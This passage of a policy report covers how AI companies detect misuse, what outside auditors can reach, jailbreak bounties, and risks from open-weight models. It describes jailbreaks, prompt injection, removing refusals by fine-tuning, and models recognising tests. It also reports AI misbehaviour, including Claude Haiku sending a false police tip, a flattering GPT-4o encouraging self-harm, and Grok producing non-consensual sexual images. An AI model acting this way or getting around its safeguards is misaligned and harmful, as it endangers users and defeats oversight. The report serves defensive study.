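The 2025 and 2026 attack results come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much stronger the successor is. The drop in cost and false refusals is easier to interpret, and it matters because a company is more likely to keep a filter running if customers hardly notice it.

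Even if a filter wrongly blocks only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, most of its alarms can be false when harmful requests are rare. If a service receives a million requests a day and ten of them seek help with a weapon, the filter would block about 500 harmless requests. Even if it caught all ten harmful ones, there would be 50 false alarms for every real case. Blocking one answer by mistake does little damage, but a company that banned every flagged customer would mostly ban innocent people. Investigators need to look at what else an account has done before the company bans it.

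These results also come from a subject where the answers themselves are dangerous. In hacking, by contrast, the same answer may help an attacker or a defender, and each request the Chinese spies made to Claude looked legitimate on its own. A filter strict enough to block those requests would also block many from security professionals. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that refusals by commercial models hampered Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach.

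Other defences are weaker than Anthropic's best. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at prompt injection, in which attackers use inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. On developers' own figures, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. The report recommends several layers of safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. This helps most when the layers fail for different reasons, as a filter on single requests and a search for odd patterns across a month of activity probably do.

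### What the company cannot see

Account checks are of little use if the attacker is using someone else's account, because the company checked the account's owner. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the use to the customer's account. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

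People who misuse a model can disguise themselves cheaply. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the Russian operators in its October report connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using automated sign-ups and free trials to replace accounts as they lost them.

Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models, so that each company sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers' activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that they may use different models at different stages. The 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian operation that returned after OpenAI had disrupted it and asked ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be other companies' video generators.

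Two of the 2026 reports seem to describe parts of the same organisation's activity. Anthropic linked a Claude user in the Central African Republic to Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs of the same organisation behind a Latin American campaign that used ChatGPT. Companies can share such findings, but when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no company has a record of that use to share.

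Much of the harm happens outside AI companies' view. Anthropic writes that its visibility into influence operations "ends once it's live", so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened next. The Central African user was writing scripts for a local radio station, and Anthropic found the account only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group. In another case, Google had only outside evidence. Its researchers found criminals planning to use a zero-day exploit. Judging by the exploit's textbook style and invented severity score, an AI model had probably helped to write it. The researchers did not believe the model was Gemini, so Google had no account to close and told the software's vendor instead.

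### When the company could have acted sooner

Elon Musk's company xAI was able to see the misuse of its chatbot, Grok. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI also owned, replied to photographs of women and sometimes children by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI had the requests, the accounts and the pictures, but the best-known counts came from outside the company. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, counting more cautiously, estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Anyone trying to work out how many images showed real people who had not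 consented would also need the original photographs and requests.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented, and got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

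xAI had less reason than its rivals to look for this kind of misuse, since it had advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the previous summer. The company could change Grok's rules for every user at once, but somebody still had to want the change. In this case, much of the pressure came from people who could see the pictures. Had Grok sent them privately, there would have been far less for outsiders to count.

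A company that wants to catch problems can be slow to do so even when it runs the model itself and has no stolen keys or disguised users to contend with. In July 2026, during Anthropic's own use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, whose operators treated it as spam. Nobody had asked for a false tip, so this was a fault in the model's behaviour and not misuse, but the company had to find it in the same way, by checking records of what the model had done. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The company disclosed the case in October along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

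### Reports that outsiders can only partly check

When Anthropic published its findings in September 2026, an X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Outsiders cannot verify many of the details. Only someone with the request logs can confirm that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the spies' work in 2025, and Anthropic's report on that case named no victims and listed no network addresses or other traces that defenders could look for in their own records.

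The 2026 report is easier to check. Anthropic lists such traces for several operations and notes that Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods, an attack through hotel wifi. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the Central African case. OpenAI, however, did not name the publications that had printed articles by the fake Iranian journalists, which makes it harder for others to look for articles it missed.

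A company has little reason to invent a case in which its product helped criminals, so the cases it reports are probably real. But it does have reasons to make them sound dramatic. A frightening case makes the model look capable and the company look alert, and it also supports the rules Anthropic wants for its competitors. Claims about how new or autonomous an attack was therefore deserve more doubt than the claim that it happened.

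The reports are least informative about the misuse that companies missed. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable, not as typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. If a company bans twice as many accounts as the year before, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. Anthropic also found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harm. But it would also have found no hacking if the hackers had escaped notice.

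A company can roughly estimate how much misuse it catches by checking whether it had already found the operations that outsiders uncover. If journalists and security firms uncovered ten operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already found six, it would be catching about 60 per cent of such operations. The true figure could be lower, since the operations outsiders can find may also be easier for the company to notice. Evaluators with access to the logs could check the estimate directly, and a company could publish it without identifying any customers.

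## What outside researchers find, and what access they need

People outside an AI company seldom see how its customers misuse a model, but they can look for flaws in the model itself. What they find depends on how much of the system they can reach. Black-box access lets them only send requests and read the answers. White-box access also lets them inspect and alter the weights, and grey-box access lies in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, internal test results and other information about how the developer made the model.

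| Access | What it newly allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Sending requests and studying the answers | Which part of the system produced an answer |
| Deeper service access | Seeing the probabilities behind an answer, fine-tuning through the developer's service, or studying summaries of other people's use | Most of the model's internal activity |
| Weights | Tracing internal activity, calculating attacks, removing safeguards to see what the model can do without them | What the model learned from |
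| Weights and training data | Tracing a problem to its source | How other people use the model |

A higher level of access doesn't always include everything available at the lower levels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business running another company's model may hold the logs and the agents' action records without having the weights. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and examine its internals, but that won't show them what an attacker did with another copy.

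### With an ordinary account

Outsiders can find some serious flaws without special access. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in languages with little training text. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list this among many flaws that outsiders found in models after release. They argue that a company's own safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent users around the world. For example, a team that tests mostly in English could easily miss a weakness in Zulu.

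Unlike testing bare weights, testing through the public service also shows how the product behaves with all its filters in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this kind of access as the minimum for an informative audit.

The main weakness of outside testing is that it can show that a failure exists but not that none remain. When a service rejects a request, the tester often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), so a good result may mean only that the model recognised the test.

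Even invited testers often have little more access than this, and little time. Apollo Research, a safety lab, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### Through a deeper service

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and some services share a few of these probabilities, which can save testers a lot of guesswork. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, whereas the probabilities could reveal the risk straight away. They can also reveal more than the developer intended. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and others used such probabilities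 to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture.

Researchers who can fine-tune a model can find another kind of flaw, one that ordinary questioning would not reveal. In 2023, several teams found that customers could use companies' fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training. Longpre and colleagues describe some of the methods as undetectable, so inspecting customers' training examples may not catch everyone who does this.

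Outsiders can also study records of how people use a model, if the company lets them. In spring 2026 Anthropic allowed groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the non-profit evaluator METR, to design their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential work, such as legal or financial questions. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

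None of the three groups set out to study misuse, but some of the categories they found described it, such as people seeking advice on a prohibited activity. Anthropic released most of these categories and withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. It altered or removed less than 5 per cent of the categories in each study and told the researchers why. The partners could publish findings that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic chose the partners, and since nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations, a badly worded question could produce misleading categories that were hard to spot. The studies are still the closest that outsiders have come to the traffic a company searches for misuse, and downloading a model's weights would not have given them this access.

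### With the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can watch what happens inside it while it writes an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the tester can only see whether the answers seem to pander, but having the weights also lets them check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be pandering in this way.

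Recent results suggest that access to a model's internals helps researchers. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Che and others, which found that testers with this access tested a model's safeguards more effectively than they could by sending requests alone. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff had found that probes reading Claude's internal activity and its external filters each caught some harmful exchanges that the other missed. Outsiders could not have discovered this on Claude, although they could try the same method on an open-weight model.

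With the weights, a tester can also remove a model's safety training and measure what the model can do without it. This is the right test for an open-weight model, since an attacker can do the same. It matters for a closed model too, in case someone steals the weights or finds a way past the refusals.

A developer doesn't have to publish weights to allow such work. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without copying the model, or bring them to a secure room on site, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. Either arrangement would address the technical argument for open weights but not the political one, because the company would still choose who gets in. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

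### With the training data: the LAION-5B audit

The non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a public index of billions of links to online images, with their captions. Stability AI used it to train Stable Diffusion. In September 2023, a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords warned David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that a public dataset might contain child sexual abuse material.

Thiel's team searched part of the index by hashing, which reduces each image to a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of known abuse images. The team worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to identify the material, and reported the links to the police, according to Fortune (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts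 confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because the team checked only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), and matching against known images can't find new ones.

Before the audit, experts thought that image generators produced abusive pictures of children by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* showed that some models had trained on abuse images directly. It would have been hard to establish this by testing Stable Diffusion's outputs, or even by studying its weights.

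LAION took down LAION-5B and a smaller dataset just before the report came out. It put LAION-5B back online the following year with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Removing the links did not change the models already trained on the dataset.

The case is strong evidence for open data, but it doesn't show that openness brings quick scrutiny. Stable Diffusion had been public for about 13 months when Thiel started work. He told Fortune that enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures seemed to have built the dataset. Because the index was open, offenders could also have searched it for the same links.

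### Attacks that carry over to closed models

The strings that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 show why the weights matter to attackers as well as to testers. A researcher who has the weights can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search for changes that make the model comply. Without the weights, the search is mostly trial and error. The strings look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think people or black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them.

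Anyone with an account can try an attack found on an open model against a closed one. Casper and colleagues write that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. Closed companies therefore learned of weaknesses that their own testing had not removed and got examples to train against, but attackers got the same examples.

The strings were of little use for misusing Llama 2, since fine-tuning could remove its refusals altogether. They were more useful against closed models, which attackers can't fine-tune as freely, but the companies that run those models could also respond for all their customers at once. This research on open models therefore created risks and benefits mainly for closed ones.

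A successful attack may also make the model less capable. When Anthropic's testers used some of the methods that got past its 2025 classifiers, Claude's score on a set of advanced science questions fell from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. Other methods lowered the score less, so companies can't count on this effect for protection.

### Rules that deter honest testers

A researcher who wants to find out whether a model will help with something forbidden has to ask it to. Longpre and colleagues reviewed companies' terms of service and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation, and the researcher might need that account for other work.

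The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account. Suspensions can quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

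American researchers also risk lawsuits. One law lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and another lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the first law, CyberScoop reports, but companies can still sue. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

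These rules do little to stop criminals, who can use stolen accounts, but they change what honest people study. Researchers told Longpre's group that some colleagues chose milder tests or shared their results only with close contacts. Much of the research focused on OpenAI's models and on Llama 2, which people could test at home without risking the loss of an account. Open models' advantage for research therefore comes partly from closed companies' rules, which those companies could change without publishing any weights.

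A researcher who finds a flaw may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that did address AI, 90 per cent accepted reports about copying a model, which threatens the company's own property, but only 27 per cent accepted reports about jailbreaks, which let people misuse the product.

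### Safe harbours and who has adopted them

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeal and restore any account it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing if they found other people's private data.

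Attackers could pose as researchers, as the Chinese group did when it told Claude that it was testing defences. This is a small problem for the legal promise, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did, but a bigger one for the technical promise, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the activity is going on. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them their own access keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Thieves could still steal a key, but the company would know which institution to contact.

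Neither promise protects anyone from criminal prosecution. In some countries, making certain kinds of images is a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard, so only governments can make that research legally safe.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, examines how outsiders report flaws. Piao and colleagues summarize the proposed reforms as standard reports, legal protection, and relays that pass a report along the supply chain. A relay would be useful for a flaw like the one Zou found, which affected models from several companies. Without one, the finder has to contact each company separately, and businesses that have built products on a vulnerable model may never hear about the flaw.

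Companies have only partly adopted the 2024 proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt, but it protects researchers only where they do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened reward programmes that let some outsiders attack their models, but on much narrower terms than Longpre and colleagues proposed.

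### What bug bounties have bought

A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they report. Bug bounties have worked well for ordinary software. OpenAI's security programme rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The best-documented example of outsiders finding model flaws is the week-long public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. All four successful entrants got through in the last two days, so a five-day test would have missed these successes. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, found the only universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of effort, and nearly all participants earned nothing.

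The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. After this and further testing, Anthropic switched to checking requests and answers together, which more than halved successful attacks by human testers. The new method needed 50 per cent more computing until the company added its lightweight first check.

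Both companies have since moved their searches for the most dangerous jailbreaks into private programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a similar jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply to join either programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after fixing it.

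Secrecy makes sense while a dangerous flaw is unfixed. After the company fixes it, continued secrecy prevents other developers from checking whether their models have the same weakness, and the public from learning how long the fix took. Open-model research has the opposite problem because everyone learns of the flaw, including people who will exploit it.

OpenAI also opened a public programme in March 2026 that pays for reports of safety problems. It covers ways to hijack OpenAI's agents or evade account bans, among other things, but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher who finds a jailbreak on a subject the private programmes don't cover therefore has less reason to report it.

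### How much the community looks

The case for openness depends on people examining what developers release, just as Linus's law depends on having enough testers. Nobody has a good count of how many open-weight models get a serious safety audit, but the available evidence suggests that attention is very uneven.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open models on their own machines. More than 61,000 people commented there between March 2023 and January 2025. In the sampled discussions, the typical participant left a single comment, and a small core wrote much of the rest. People mainly wanted privacy, reliability, room to experiment and freedom from what they saw as censorship. They also built datasets and testing tools for one another, but auditing models for misuse was not among the main reasons they gave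 for taking part. Some wanted to remove the refusals that a safety researcher would try to strengthen.

Users also switch to each new model that beats the last, according to earlier work cited by Lee and colleagues. An old model can thus lose most of its testers while anyone can still download it. Training data gets even less attention. Knowing Machines, a research project on the subject, observes that few people have spent time looking at what the datasets contain.

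Developers of open-weight models don't necessarily explain their safety work either. Researchers sent nine companies a questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. xAI did not, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, three companies known for open-weight models. Outsiders can test those three companies' models, but they can't learn from the weights what the developers tested before release or what they chose to ignore.

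Careful scrutiny usually takes a paid specialist. Thiel worked at a university, with help from child-protection charities. Companies fund bounties and give some researchers free use of their models, but they also decide what those researchers may look for. Longpre and colleagues describe the access programmes as underfunded and too dependent on the companies. Researchers can study open-weight models without asking permission, but they still need funding for their salaries.

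Even a careful report may not lead to a fix. LAION acted before the report on its dataset came out, but that report concerned illegal images and was about to become public. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told several companies that an invisible change to text could fool their language software. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

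## Getting a countermeasure to every copy of a model

A company can fix a flaw for every user only if it still runs the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for all users, including those who had never heard of the problem and those who had enjoyed the flattery.

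*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People have been downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in it, the company could only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

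Switching to a new version of a model takes work, even for people who want to do it. A hospital that had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and test the result. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that downstream developers may not adopt an update. Since many applications rely on a few base models, one unfixed flaw in a model can cause failures in many applications.

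Taking the old weights off the original page makes them harder to find but doesn't stop anyone from using or sharing copies they already have.

### Who wants the fix

Patches for open-source software also depend on each owner to install them, but most owners want the patch because the flaw leaves their own machines open to attack.

Some model flaws harm the person running the model, who then has good reason to install a safer version. For example, an email assistant built on an open-weight model might obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. But if the flaw is that the model will write scam messages, a scammer running a private copy would lose a useful tool by updating it, so faster or easier updates would not help. Even if 99 per cent of users adopt the safer version, the remaining 1 per cent may include everyone who meant harm.

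Another difference is that patching a server protects it from a given attack whatever software the attacker has, while releasing a safer version of a model doesn't protect anyone from a scammer who still has the old one.

The problem eases a little over time, because a misuser who wants a more capable model eventually has to download a newer one, and its developer may have built in stronger safeguards. This helps only if the safeguards still work on a machine that the misuser controls.

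### How people remove refusals

Trained refusals mostly don't survive on such a machine. A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers add refusals afterwards, which changes how the model responds to harmful requests much more than what it knows, so fine-tuning can undo them. OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities.

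In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with many settings for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but no longer works well is of little use to a criminal. They then rated how fully each model helped with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were just as easy to alter. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, so the hospital in the earlier example could remove some of them by accident.

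Many people publish models whose refusals have been deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of the copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models, but the copies on other accounts and sites don't depend on it, and they would still work if Hugging Face deleted every original.

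Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work, and about 338 a month after that. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Its count of altered models is much closer to 10a Labs' total of 12,360, which includes copies, blends of several models and training datasets, than to 10a Labs' count of originals. Neither total can be taken as the number of distinct models that people altered.

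The counts are also a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group. The altered models were most often small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fewer people have the hardware and skill to alter the largest models, but once someone publishes an altered version, nobody else has to repeat the work.

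### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering pretraining data. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents that could bear on weapons. A simple search then checked each training document for those terms and let more than 90 per cent through. In the fuller version, a small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

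The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. It tested them on a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss in unrelated subjects.

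The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted this training. Defences that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing costs alone would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text needed for the attack to be harder to get than the computing power. The stand-in dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to build, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

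In the main known failure, the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, and it answered about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, made the models worse at using such text, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team points out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it. A model that knows little biology may also be bad at finding the right paper, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

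Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. It seems to work well on large bodies of technical knowledge, but it has done much less to stop models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. It is an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two require much of the same knowledge.

Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training may achieve little, because the model still trains on a lot of it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut.

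### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. In a method called TAR, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive it. Other methods, called unlearning, try to erase the knowledge after pretraining.

Defences against hostile fine-tuning have performed much better in their developers' tests than in other researchers' tests. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

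Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, five of which had defences of this sort. TAR did best against the worst attack, lowering the harmfulness score by 0.12. But the defence had already damaged the model, which scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

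Some of these defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. In the best case, carefully tuning the defence cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect an honest business whose fine-tuning data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

This is also good evidence for letting outsiders test safeguards, because developers who relied on the inventors' figures would have been far too confident in what they released.

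### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering limits legitimate users, because a vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the developer left out. A company could train one model with virology and another without it, but each extra version requires another full training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get many versions from one run. The team came mainly from the company AE Studio, with two members from Anthropic. This is the research on modular training that Anthropic cites as promising for open-weight models.

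Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each restricted subject, alongside a large core. If x is what enters this part of the layer, the output is

core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + …,

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text the core always learns, and now and then a random module is switched on too, so that the core gets used to working with or without it. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

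The team measured the effect by comparing the altered model with an ordinary model at different points in the ordinary model's training. A score of 0.6 on virology means the altered model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did after 60 per cent of its training. The score should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for those it removes.

| What the model had to predict | Goal | GRAM | Filtering |
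|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories on general topics | High | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Children's stories on topics the team kept | High | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Children's stories about deadlines, a topic it removed | Low | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Removed technical subjects, with half the training data unlabelled | Low | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The stories came from a deliberately simple experiment with a tiny model. The last row comes from an 800-million-parameter model whose restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. This result is the most interesting because no developer can label everything in a huge dataset correctly. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model learns from it. The researchers think that in GRAM, a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the unlabelled text teaches.

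GRAM needed a fifth of the computing that filtering did to produce five versions of a model. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results were close to filtering's, and both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models.

For an open release, a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers for users it has checked. There is still little evidence that this would withstand attack. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens of the removed material, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, but not whether the models could help anyone do something dangerous. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training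 that turns a raw model into an assistant, or works in the largest models. If a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) pursues a similar goal without extra modules, by training one set of weights to offer different tiers of access. If a published model still contains its private abilities, there is also a risk that the means of unlocking them could leak, and the developer could not change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded.

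### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer can also look for a model's worst uses before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had machine-learning skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

They first removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on specialist questions, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they gave it 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

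The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, by one point on one test and scored below it on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. The hacking training made little difference. Every version scored below o3 on the hacking tests, and none could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

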